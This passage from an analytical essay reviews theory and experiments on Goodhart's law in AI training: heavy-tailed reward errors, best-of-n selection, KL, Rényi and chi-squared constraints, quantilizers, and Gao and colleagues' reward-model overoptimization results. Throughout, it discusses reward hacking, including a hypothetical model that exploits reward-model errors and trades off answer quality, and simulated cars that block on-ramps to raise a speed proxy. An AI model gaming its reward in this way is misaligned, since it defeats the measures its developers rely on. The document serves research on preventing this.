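*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper, explains the contrast by asking how a very high total is most likely to arise. Suppose that G and ξ have the same normal distribution, with density proportional to exp(−x²/2), and that they add up to 10. Getting all 10 points from one of them has a density proportional to e^(−50), and getting 5 from each has a density proportional to e^(−25), so an even split is far more probable. The top scorers at the audition then play well and also have a generous judge. With densities proportional to exp(−√|x|) and a total of 100, the comparison reverses. Getting all 100 points from one of them has a density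 proportional to e^(−10), and getting 50 from each has a density proportional to about e^(−14.1), so the lopsided outcome is about 60 times as probable. If the error has the heavier tail, the huge value is almost always an error. If the target has the heavier tail by a sufficient margin, selection finds very large target values with hardly any error.

The proof of Theorem 5 uses the same point for ordinary players. To reach a threshold of 100, a player of quality 0 needs an error above 100 and a player of quality 2 needs one above 98. Under the 1/x³ law, the better player is only 6% more likely to pass, and this advantage shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. The mix of quality among ordinary players who pass is therefore nearly the same as among those who applied. The rest of the proof shows that unusual players, including those good enough to pass on quality alone, are too rare to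 move the average. With a standard normal error, by contrast, the player of quality 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as the player of quality 0 at a threshold of only 10. The proof of Theorem 6 uses such ratios to show that, for any quality level c, the number of passing players below c becomes negligible compared with the number above c + 1 as the threshold rises.

The theorems describe a limit, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n, with the target's standard deviation at 2 and the error's at 1 in most cases. With normal errors, the target kept rising up to 65,536 draws. In five of six combinations with log-normal or Student-t errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 draws, then declined. In the sixth, it peaked much later. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic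 Goodhart for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, but its bound limits how high the proxy can go and doesn't rule out this decline in the target.

Independence also guarantees that the players who pass are no worse on average than the whole pool. A player with a higher G needs a smaller error to pass, and so is at least as likely to pass. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected that "catastrophic" is a strange word for ending up where one began. The reply was that the word was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while learning another. The violinist who practised twelve hours a day ended up far below her starting point, and independent noise alone can't cause that kind of decline in a selected group.

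### Useless and harmful selection

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) instead study the correlation between M and G within the top fraction α of scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it turns negative, which makes further selection harmful.

When the target and error are both normal, the correlation falls to zero very slowly. When the target is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the average target rises to a plateau. If the error instead follows a power law, the average rises, then drops sharply and returns to its starting value.

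The drop occurs because, under a power law, errors above a higher cutoff exceed it by more on average. If the error's density falls as x^(−4), errors above x average 1.5x. Among cases that pass a threshold of 10, those with G = 0 need an error of at least 10 and average a score of 15. Those with G = 1 need an error of only 9 and average a score of 14.5. The worse cases score higher on average, so raising the threshold further removes a larger share of the better ones.

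El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on selectivity from this. If M and G have an overall correlation ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule depends heavily on the distributions. When the target also follows a power law, the damage can begin at a much stricter level of selection. In one of their examples, the rule gives a limit of 1 in 256, but the strong effect appears only at about the top 1 in 4 million.

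### A target with a ceiling

Many targets can't rise without limit. A program passes its tests or fails them. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze bounded targets and find three regimes, which a target of 0 or 1 with equal odds illustrates well. A score of s requires an error of s − 1 if the target is 1, and an error of s if the target is 0. If p is the density of the error, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the target is 1:

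P(G = 1 | M = s) / P(G = 0 | M = s) = p(s − 1) / p(s).

For a standard normal error, this ratio is e^(s − 1/2), which grows without limit. For a Laplace error with scale 1, whose density is two exponential tails back to back, it equals e at every score from 1 upwards. For a Student-t error, it rises at first and then falls back towards 1. The table gives the resulting probability that the target is 1, with three degrees of freedom for the Student-t error.

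| Score s | Normal error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | above 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Limit | 1 | e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.73 | 0.5 |

In the last column, a score of about 2.3 is the strongest evidence of success. A score of 100 is almost no evidence, because an error of 100 is nearly as probable as an error of 99.

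The general rule of Gui and colleagues depends on λ, the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls in the far tail. At extreme scores, the probability of each target value r is its original probability multiplied by e^(λr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Normal errors have an infinite λ, so all the probability goes to the highest target value. Laplace errors with scale b have λ = 1/b. Student-t errors have λ = 0, which leaves the original probabilities unchanged.

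They also show that a higher score never predicts a worse outcome if the error is independent of the target and has a log-concave density, meaning that the density's logarithm never bends upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. With such errors, best-of-n never gets worse as n grows. For any other independent error with a smooth enough density, there is some two-valued target for which a higher score sometimes predicts a worse outcome.

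These results do not guarantee that a failure will appear at a practical value of n. For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the return to the original average scales roughly as n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30, so the return has barely begun when ν = 30. Best-of-n mostly depends on the top 1/n of scores, so a defect confined to the top 0.01% can change the result of best-of-16 by at most 0.16% of the target's range, but it can dominate the result when n is in the tens of thousands.

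### When the error depends on the target

So far, good and bad cases have drawn their errors from the same distribution. Without that assumption, light tails no longer guarantee success.

Kwa and colleagues give a small counterexample in a footnote. Let the target G be standard normal. The error in the proxy is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of G, and the error is always light-tailed. If the same normal error applied to every case, G would rise on average by a fifth of each gain in the proxy, without limit. With no error in the best cases, strong selection instead picks mostly mediocre cases with large errors. A score above 6 requires either G above 6, which has a probability of about one in a billion, or a mediocre case with a large error, which is over a million times as likely.

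Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average target as 0. It should be 1, because a normal error still favors the largest G within the mediocre band, but they correctly conclude that the target does not rise to infinity.

Selection can also leave the target worse than no selection at all. Gui and colleagues prove that if the error is normal but its spread depends on the target, extreme scores come from whichever target value has the widest error. Take the target of 0 or 1 again, and let the error's standard deviation be 2 when the target is 0 and 1 when it is 1. The odds in favor of 1 at score s are then

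2 · exp( s²/8 − (s − 1)²/2 ).

The probability of success is 0.69 at a score of 1 and 0.67 at a score of 2, but it falls to 0.14 at 4 and 0.015 at 5, compared with 0.5 for a random pick. The spread of the error affects the exponent through s², while the target's contribution grows only in proportion to s, so the spread always outweighs the target at high enough scores.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi study dependence in two families of distributions. They write G = M + ξ in their definitions but use M = G + ξ in their results, which is also the convention here.

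Their first family has jointly normal G and ξ, with covariance c. For large m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2c).

With the audition's variances of 4 and 1, the share that reaches the target is 0.8 if c = 0, about 0.71 if c = 1, and exactly 1 if c = −1. The last case matches the upstream equation, G = M + noise, where ξ is the noise with its sign reversed and its covariance with G is −Var(ξ). An upstream proxy's "error" therefore tends to be low when the target is high, by just enough to bring the share to 1.

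The correlation between M and G within the selected group still goes to zero, because scores in a very thin top slice hardly differ and so predict little of the variation in the target. The average target still rises, so the effect is benign in their sense. In this family, a proxy that works in the ordinary range also works at the extremes, because jointly normal variables have the same linear relation everywhere.

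In the second family, the target is exponential with mean 1, and large errors are concentrated where the target is small. Across all cases, the error follows a power law with P(ξ > x) = 1/x^k for x above 1. Given a very high score m, the average target is about 1/m^k. At m = 100, that is 0.0001 if k = 2 and 0.00000001 if k = 4, so the target falls faster when the tail is lighter. This happens because a case with target G has an error above x with probability exp(−G(x^k − 1)). A larger k makes such an error much less likely at ordinary values of G, so when one does occur, G must be even closer to zero.

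Light tails are not necessarily worse here in practice, because they also delay the collapse. With k = 4, errors start to dominate at a score of about 10, which one case in several thousand reaches. With k = 10, this happens at about 37, a score that would take around 10¹⁵ random draws to find. The overall correlation between M and G is about 0.88 for k = 4 and 0.99 for k = 10, so the proxy that eventually collapses faster is the better one by the usual measure.

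El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the most extreme example. Their target can be arbitrarily bad, and the error follows a power law with a slightly thicker tail for worse targets. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the target, so a designer who checked the proxy for bias and variance at each value would find nothing wrong. As selection gets stronger, the average target among the selected cases goes to minus infinity, because selection favors the cases where the error has the thickest tail, and here those are among the worst outcomes.

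### Regressional causes with extreme effects

In all of these examples, the process that turns targets into scores works the same way at the extremes as it does in the middle. Only the mix of cases that reach a given score changes, so these failures are regressional in cause, even when their effects look extremal. In the Student-t column of the table, expected quality rises with the score up to about 2.3 and falls after that, although the equation behind the scores is the same throughout.

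*When is Goodhart catastrophic* describes its subject as regressional Goodhart, and one of its writers said in the discussion that extremal failures are probably more important overall. Another commenter doubted that independent noise captures the usual worry at all. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but they would not in a world where lifelike imitations of people far outnumbered actual people. Such imitations produce the proxy in a new way, which is poorly described as a larger random error drawn from the old distribution.

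The additive notation can hide this difference, because anyone can define ξ as M − G. For the violinist's academy, ξ is 0.5(X − 2)², where X is her hours of practice. If ξ can depend on G or its causes in any way, M = G + ξ holds for every proxy and so cannot explain why a particular one fails.

The right remedy still depends on the cause. A second judge whose errors are independent of the first judge's would expose most of the undeserving winners at an audition. A more accurate count of practice hours would not have helped the academy, which already knew exactly how long the violinist practised. Rescoring an answer with the same reward model usually repeats the error, so even a regressional failure requires a check other than rescoring.

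### Do the theorems justify a limit on AI optimization?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that a trained AI system always departs from what its developers want, because training is imperfect and nobody can write human preferences down exactly. Citing El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka, they say that this discrepancy can become harmful under strong optimization, depending on the tail of its distribution. Since the true goal has no formal description, nobody can measure that tail or predict when optimization will become harmful. They draw the much broader conclusion that general-purpose AI needs a "principled limit" on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

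Part of this is well supported. A high correlation between proxy and target in ordinary conditions doesn't guarantee that the proxy will track the target under strong selection, and a finite sample can't reveal a defect that appears only at scores more extreme than any in the sample.

The step from an unknown tail to a harmful one is weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, but they still call the strong form of Goodhart's law a plausible default. They argue that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than the target, which they consider unlikely for complex human preferences. This requirement is wrong when the error is independent of the target. If the target is either 0 or 1, it has no tail, so a normally distributed error has a thicker one, yet selection still drives the target to 1. Theorem 6 likewise allows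 the error to have a thicker tail than the target. When the error depends on the target, comparing their overall tails can't show whether the strong form holds, because that depends on which target values produce the largest errors.

The strong form is also milder than it sounds when the noise in the proxy is independent of the target, because a selected group then never does worse than an unselected one. Selection can push the target below its starting point only if the two are dependent, and the theorem in which the target goes to minus infinity proves only that such distributions exist. The further claim that general-purpose AI would escape human control rests on separate premises about agents seeking resources and resisting correction.

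All of these limits also assume unlimited selection. Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores are bounded and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The relevant property is the shape of the distribution over the range that an optimizer actually reaches, and this can be measured. In their tests, the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails.

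The proposed limit is also hard to apply, because nobody can calculate a safety margin without knowing where the breaking point is. The theorems better support the narrower rule that Gui and colleagues give for best-of-n, which is never to assume that a rising curve continues beyond the number of samples for which someone has checked the target.

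## Theorems on constraints: what a KL limit can and cannot guarantee

The theorems on selection place no limit on optimization. When developers train a language model against a reward model, a KL penalty usually constrains the optimization. According to Kwa and colleagues, its main purpose is to limit the damage from errors in the reward model by keeping the optimized model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

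### The penalty as a cost of effort

Suppose that daily practice, X, is normally distributed among the students at the violinist's academy, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. This makes a few values negative, but that doesn't matter here. An optimizer may replace this distribution with any other. Its objective is the average of the proxy, M = 4X + 2, minus β for every nat of KL divergence from the original distribution.

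The exact solution is then another normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean 2 + 4/β. The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means, so the penalty for shifting the mean by a hours is β·a²/2. This is the violinist's c·a²/2 with β in place of c.

The target is Y = 6X − 0.5X², and its average starts at 9.5. The average peaks at 17.5 when the mean of X is six hours, which takes 8 nats of KL divergence. It returns to 9.5 at a mean of ten hours (32 nats) and falls to −0.5 at twelve hours (50 nats). Best-of-n sampling needs about 8,000 draws to reach 8 nats and about 200 trillion to reach 32.

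A KL penalty helps here if β is large enough to stop the optimizer before 32 nats. But the right budget depends on the part of the curve nobody has observed. If all the academy's students were like the second student, whose curve keeps rising in a straight line after three hours, every extra nat would be an improvement. The divergence is the same in both cases because it depends only on how practice times change, not on how they affect the playing.

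One guarantee doesn't depend on the curve. For rewards between 0 and R_max, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard inequality to show that the average reward can rise by at most R_max · √(KL/2). The same inequality limits how far the average can fall, and it applies to a bounded target as well as to a proxy. At 0.02 nats, the target's average can fall by at most 10% of its range. At 2 nats, the limit is the whole range, so the guarantee rules out nothing at the 8 nats that would be best for the violinists.

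### How a heavy tail defeats the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if a score has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, then for any target mean and any positive KL limit, some other distribution reaches the target while keeping its KL divergence from the original within the limit.

The proof constructs it. Choose a high level t, and raise the total probability of all scores above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities on either side of t. Since a share c/t of cases now scores more than t, the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is roughly

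(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(score > t) ).

The table gives the divergence for c = 10 and three kinds of tail.

| Level t | New share above t | Tail 1/x³ | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats | 5,000 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats | 50,000 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

The mean rises by about 10 in every row of the exponential and normal columns. It rises by about 15 in the power-law column, because scores above t average 1.5t.

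The difference comes from the logarithm in the KL divergence. Under the power law, scores above 10,000 originally have a probability of one in a trillion, and the new distribution makes them a billion times as likely. The logarithm of a billion is only about 21, and the KL divergence weights it by the new probability of such scores, which is one in a thousand. As t grows, the logarithm increases much more slowly than the share c/t shrinks, so their product approaches zero. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows about as fast as c/t shrinks, so the product does not approach zero. Stretching the whole exponential distribution instead raises the mean by 10 with a KL divergence of about 7.6 nats, the minimum for that increase.

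By Theorem 2, when the tails are light, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the mean, and the mean returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero.

If the target is light-tailed and the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, the proxy can rise without limit at almost no KL divergence (Theorem 1), while the target can hardly rise (Theorem 2). If the target is normal, its average can move by at most √(2·KL) standard deviations in either direction, which is 0.2 at 0.02 nats. A small KL divergence therefore still protects such a target from large losses, but it can't guarantee that a higher score means better answers.

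A language model chooses one token at a time, and the KL penalty applies to those choices. Theorem 3 extends the result to this setting if the score depends only on the finished text. Each text comes from only one sequence of tokens, so any distribution over texts can be produced by some rule for choosing tokens. The divergences of the individual choices add up to the divergence between the distributions over texts, so their total can be just as small.

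### When the penalty works

Unlike the first three theorems, Theorem 4 requires the error to be independent of the target. It assumes that the proxy is the sum of a target G and an error ξ, that both are light-tailed, that G has no upper limit, and that the proxy has a continuous distribution. The average value of G under the optimal policy then rises to infinity as β goes to zero.

Independence matters because of the form of the exact solution, which multiplies the original probabilities by

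e^((G + ξ)/β) = e^(G/β) · e^(ξ/β).

If ξ is independent of G, the second factor does not affect the distribution of G, which is the same as if the designer had rewarded G directly with the same β. The errors only add to the divergence. At the audition, where quality has variance 4 and the judge's error has variance 1, quality rises by 4/β and the error by 1/β. They contribute 2/β² and 0.5/β² to the KL divergence, so a fifth of it comes from the judge's errors. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(ξ/β) is infinite for every β, and no optimal policy exists.

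The violinist example doesn't meet these conditions, and its average target falls after 8 nats even though no tail is heavy. The proxy is normally distributed, and its error, 0.5(X − 2)², has a light tail. The target falls because it and the error both depend on X, and the target can't exceed 18. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models also violate independence, and suggest that this is why the target fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

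### Would training find the bad policy?

Theorems 1 and 3 prove that a bad policy exists, but they don't prove that training will find it. In the power-law example, a model that learns from its own samples would at first produce an answer scoring above 10,000 about once in a trillion tries. Kwa and colleagues also note that these policies are only one family among many that score well. They think it more likely that, with a fixed β, the score and the divergence both grow without limit, which could let the target rise too.

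They are more worried about two variations. One rewards the model through a bounded function of its average score. Once that function is close to its maximum, raising the score further adds almost no reward, so the optimizer does better by reducing the divergence to nearly zero, which returns the target to its original level.

The other variation holds the divergence at a fixed value, which some developers do by adjusting β during training. Kwa and colleagues imagine a model with three settings: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward model, and how large that error is. The model can raise its score by exploiting larger errors, and offset the added divergence by lowering either the quality of its ordinary answers or the frequency of the exploits. When the score is already huge, almost all of it comes from the exploits, so lowering quality reduces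 the score less than exploiting less often would. The argument is plausible, but they don't prove it, and it assumes that training can already find the exploits.

### Limits on how far the score can rise

The construction in Theorem 1 works because the KL divergence counts a billionfold increase in probability as only 21. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 counts large increases more heavily:

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_ref[ (π/π_ref)^α ].

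The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α goes to 1. For the power law in the table, the order-2 divergence is about 13.8 nats at t = 10,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so going further into the tail now requires a larger divergence. No method can raise the mean by 10 with an order-2 divergence below 4.9 nats.

The required order depends on the tail, however. For the same power law, the construction still works at any order below 1.5, because the divergence then goes to zero as t grows. A designer who knows nothing about the tail can't be sure a given order is high enough.

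*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves a general bound for tails that shrink at least as fast as exp(−(x/K)^θ), for some positive K and θ. These tails are heavy if θ is below 1, but the family leaves out power laws. Within it, the average score can rise by at most

C · ( 2^(1/θ) · (D_α + a constant)^(1/θ) + 2 ),

where C measures the spread of the scores. A smaller θ means a heavier tail and a looser bound. The paper also gives the form of the optimal policy. In place of the exponential factor under a KL limit, a Rényi limit multiplies probabilities by (score − threshold)^(1/(α − 1)) and drops everything below the threshold.

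This theorem, like the paper's result on best-of-n, bounds only the proxy score, so a policy can satisfy the bound and still give worse answers than the original model.

Clipping the reward to a fixed range is a simpler way to limit the proxy. A bounded score can't have a heavy tail, so Theorem 1 no longer applies. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped changes in the score to between −1 and 1. But they object that clipping can create a bad proxy when extreme values matter. Profits in stock trading are heavy-tailed, and clipping gives an agent the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit. If the agent gains 1 point on each of 99 days and loses 200 on the next, it has lost 101 points overall, but its daily rewards, clipped to between −1 and 1, add up to a gain of 98.

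Clipping could solve the violinists' problem completely. If the academy stopped counting M above 26, nobody would have a reason to practise for more than six hours. But a limit of 50 would still give them a reason to practise for twelve.

### Bounding the error

Protecting the target requires a bound on the proxy's error in the cases the optimizer produces. In those cases, the average target value equals the average proxy score minus the average error, so if the error is known to be small, a high enough average score guarantees a high average target value.

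The chi-squared divergence gives such a bound. It is

χ² = E_π[ π/π_ref ] − 1,

the average probability ratio under the optimized policy, minus one. If ε² is the mean squared error of the proxy under the original distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|ξ| ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²).

This holds for any proxy, upstream or downstream, and doesn't require light tails or independence. It only requires the mean squared error to be finite, as it is for an error with the 1/x³ tail. Since the Rényi divergence of order 2 equals log(1 + χ²), a Rényi limit of order 2 or higher gives the same protection to a designer who knows ε.

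For the violinists, ε is about 0.87, and a shift of a hours makes √(1 + χ²) equal to e^(a²/2). A shift of 1.5 hours raises the average proxy to 16 and limits the average error to at most 2.7, so the average target must be at least 13.3, compared with 9.5 at the start. Its actual value is 14.4. Beyond a shift of about 2.2 hours, the bound no longer rules out a loss, although the average target peaks at a shift of 4 hours and falls below its starting value only after 8.

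A KL limit can bound the error too, but it needs different information. For any λ > 0,

E_π[ξ] ≤ ( KL + log E_ref[e^(λξ)] ) / λ.

With λ = 0.95, this guarantees the violinists an average target of at least 16 at six hours of practice, where the chi-squared bound is useless. But the academy would have to know the average of e^(0.95ξ) among its original students. About a third of that average comes from practice times more than 4.5 hours from the mean, which occur about once in 150,000 draws. By contrast, about 90% of the mean squared error comes from practice times within three hours of the mean. The KL bound is stronger because it assumes the academy knows how large the error is at the extremes, which the academy doesn't know.

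### Chi-squared regularization for language models

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared bound in a training method that adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy then makes no answer more than about 1 + R/β times as likely as it was before training. Under a KL penalty alone, the factor can reach about e^(R/β). For R/β = 10, the two factors are about 11 and 22,000.

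In their example of the effect, half of a model's answers are ordinary and worth 0.5, and 49% are worthless. Two rare answers each make up 0.5% of the output, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The reward model is trained on 100 comparisons, and there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in them. In that case, the reward model has no data on which one is good.

If the reward model is wrong about the rare answer, and that answer is worthless, a KL penalty alone with β = 0.109 raises its share from 0.5% to about 50%. With the chi-squared term added and the same β, the share is about 3%. A higher β makes the KL penalty safer, but it also limits the model's improvement where the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate version of the example to prove that no choice of β solves both problems for the KL method.

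Their main theorem compares the trained model with any alternative policy. Leaving out logarithms and some constants, with n comparisons the trained model's average true reward falls short of the alternative's by at most about

e^(2R) · √(C/n),

where C is 1 + χ² for the alternative policy. The model therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. This is a guarantee about the target, but in a particular sense. The theorem assumes that people's judgements follow the standard formula for comparisons and that the model can represent the optimal policy. The "true reward" is whatever produces those judgements. If the judges consistently prefer flattery to accuracy, flattery is part of the target that the theorem protects. It addresses errors that come from having too little data, not systematic mistakes by the judges.

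The theorem also doesn't specify which β to use. The best value depends on the unknown true reward and on how well the data cover each policy, and Huang and colleagues see no clear way to choose it from data. A default value avoids this problem but replaces √C with C in the guarantee, which weakens it for policies far from the original.

Cautious selection can also miss good answers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies methods that draw several answers and choose among them, and its bound on the loss of true reward contains the same product, ε · √(1 + χ²). It concludes that caution is worthwhile when many answers score close to the maximum, which it calls the heavy-tailed case, but that caution misses outstanding answers when high scores are rare, which it calls the light-tailed case. The scores are capped at 1, so neither case has a heavy tail in the usual sense. The paper's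 method estimates the tail for each prompt and adjusts its caution accordingly.

### Caps on the probability ratio

A stricter approach is to cap the ratio π/π_ref. If no action is more than k times as likely under π as under π_ref, the average of any nonnegative cost is at most k times its average under π_ref. This holds however bad the proxy is, because each action's contribution to the average grows by at most a factor of k.

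Jessica Taylor's quantilizers use this idea. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by the proxy and picks one at random from the top share q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The abstract of Taylor's paper, quoted in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015), gives the motivating example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. If human traders cause a crash in one week out of 100,000, an agent that picks from the top 1% of their weekly strategies causes one in at most one week out of 1,000.

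The guarantee relies on the base distribution having a low average cost. The blog post *when to use quantilization* defends a similar assumption by arguing that people may forget to penalize some possible failures but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves. If the designer knows only this average cost, the quantilizer gives the best possible lower bound on the target.

Best-of-n has the same kind of protection, with a cap of n, but it reaches a lower average proxy percentile for the same cap. With a cap of 10, a quantilizer picks from the top tenth and averages the 95th percentile of the proxy, while best-of-10 averages about the 91st.

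With either method, stronger selection weakens the guarantee in direct proportion, and repeated decisions weaken it much faster. An agent that picks from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps can make some sequences of actions ten billion times as likely as they were without selection. To cap this increase at a factor of 10 for the whole sequence, a designer has to rank complete plans instead of single steps.

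### Limits on visited states

Small changes at each step can add up to a large change in the outcome, so it matters where a designer applies the limit. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies it to the states that an agent visits. In one example, a traffic simulator has a few automated cars driving among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short travel times as long as the automated cars drive like people. But when the designers optimize average speed, these cars block the on-ramps, which speeds up highway traffic while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

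Laidlaw and colleagues measure how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there, giving later steps less weight. They call this distribution the occupancy measure. Suppose that proxy and target have a correlation r > 0 under the occupancy measure of a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Their main theorem then says that

(gain in target)/σ_G ≥ (1/r) · [ (gain in proxy)/σ_M − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ],

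where the σ's are standard deviations under the base policy and χ² compares the two occupancy measures. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the part of the proxy that the target doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − r² in standardized units. If the right-hand side is positive, the target must have improved. For the violinists, r is about 0.985, and a shift of 1.5 hours guarantees an average target of 13.6, slightly more than the earlier chi-squared bound.

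The theorem suggests maximizing the proxy minus σ_M · √(1 − r²) · √χ². *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that this keeps the agent closer to the base policy when the correlation is weak. The designer has to know r to set the penalty, which requires some measurements of the target under ordinary behaviour.

Limits on actions alone can't give this guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any penalty in a broad class that includes KL and chi-squared, there is a case in which the agent improves its penalized score while the target gets worse. The proof uses an agent that can slip from a good state into a bad one and never return. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, and the chance of slipping at each step is 1% under the base policy and 2% under the new one. The KL divergence between the policies is only about 0.004 nats per step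 in the good state. But of the discounted time the agent spends in these two states, the share spent in the good state falls from a half to about a third. If the proxy favors the bad state, the agent's gain in proxy reward exceeds the penalty. The proxy can still be correlated with the target overall, because the two agree in other states.

The same problem appeared in a simulator of diabetes care, where the target was the patient's health and the proxy put more weight on the cost of insulin. The best KL penalty on actions gave a true reward of −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6 thousand. The best chi-squared limit on states and actions gave a true reward of −47.6 thousand.

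For a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one answer, the two kinds of limit are the same, because the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ for language models that hold longer conversations or use tools. Limits on visited states are also harder to apply, because the divergence can't be calculated directly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

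Even with an exact value for the divergence, the bound may be too conservative to be useful. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both proxy and target, but the lower bound is never above zero. The theorem also doesn't cover a policy that does something the base policy never does, because the chi-squared divergence is then infinite. The bound therefore guarantees no more for an agent that finds a safe and much better way to drive than for one that blocks the on-ramp.

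## Controlled experiments: raising optimization strength against a known target

Most guarantees for constrained optimization depend on quantities a designer rarely knows, such as the proxy's error at extreme scores. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by choosing a target they can compute for every answer. They train a proxy to imitate the target, then measure the target as they optimize the proxy harder.

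In 2022, Gao and colleagues established the design that later experiments on language models followed. Measuring small effects at many levels of optimization takes a huge number of judgements, which would have been too expensive to collect from humans, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. The gold model scored pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer always counted as preferred. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

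Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which they rescaled so that the unoptimized model averaged 0. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 draws, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Two fitted curves

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score closely followed

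R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested it at n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the result well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

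The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's location. The curve crosses zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and therefore four times its KL divergence. The same method gives the peak for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
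|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back to zero at d = | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| KL at zero, relative to the peak | 4 times | e² ≈ 7.4 times |

Suppose the gold score under best-of-n selection on a proxy peaks at 2.5 nats, which takes about 32 draws. The gold score then returns to its starting value at 10 nats, which takes about 60,000 draws. At 1,000 draws, about 71% of the peak gain remains. Best-of-n can therefore use far more draws than the optimum and still give better answers than no selection.

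*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods that select among finished answers. When the target rises and then falls as optimization increases, the paper calls the peak the "hacking threshold". It also lists three other possible patterns: the target can improve throughout, get worse from the start, or get worse before it improves.

KL divergence was a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it to reach the same stage, partly because a model can change in ways that affect neither score. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

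### Regressional and extremal readings

The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d. If α is smaller than the proxy's slope, Gao and colleagues interpret the difference as regressional loss, the share of each proxy gain that is noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal loss, which grows as the optimized answers move away from those the proxy was trained on.

Two earlier examples fit this reading exactly. At the audition, quality rises by 0.8 points for every point of score, which gives a lower α and a β of zero. Under a KL penalty, the violinists' average playing improves by 4a − 0.5a² when practice rises by a hours, and the KL divergence is a²/2. Substituting a = √2·d gives

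4√2·d − d²,

which is the best-of-n formula with α = 4√2 and β = 1. The proxy rises by 4√2·d, so α shows no regressional loss, and the curve in the causal effect accounts for all of β.

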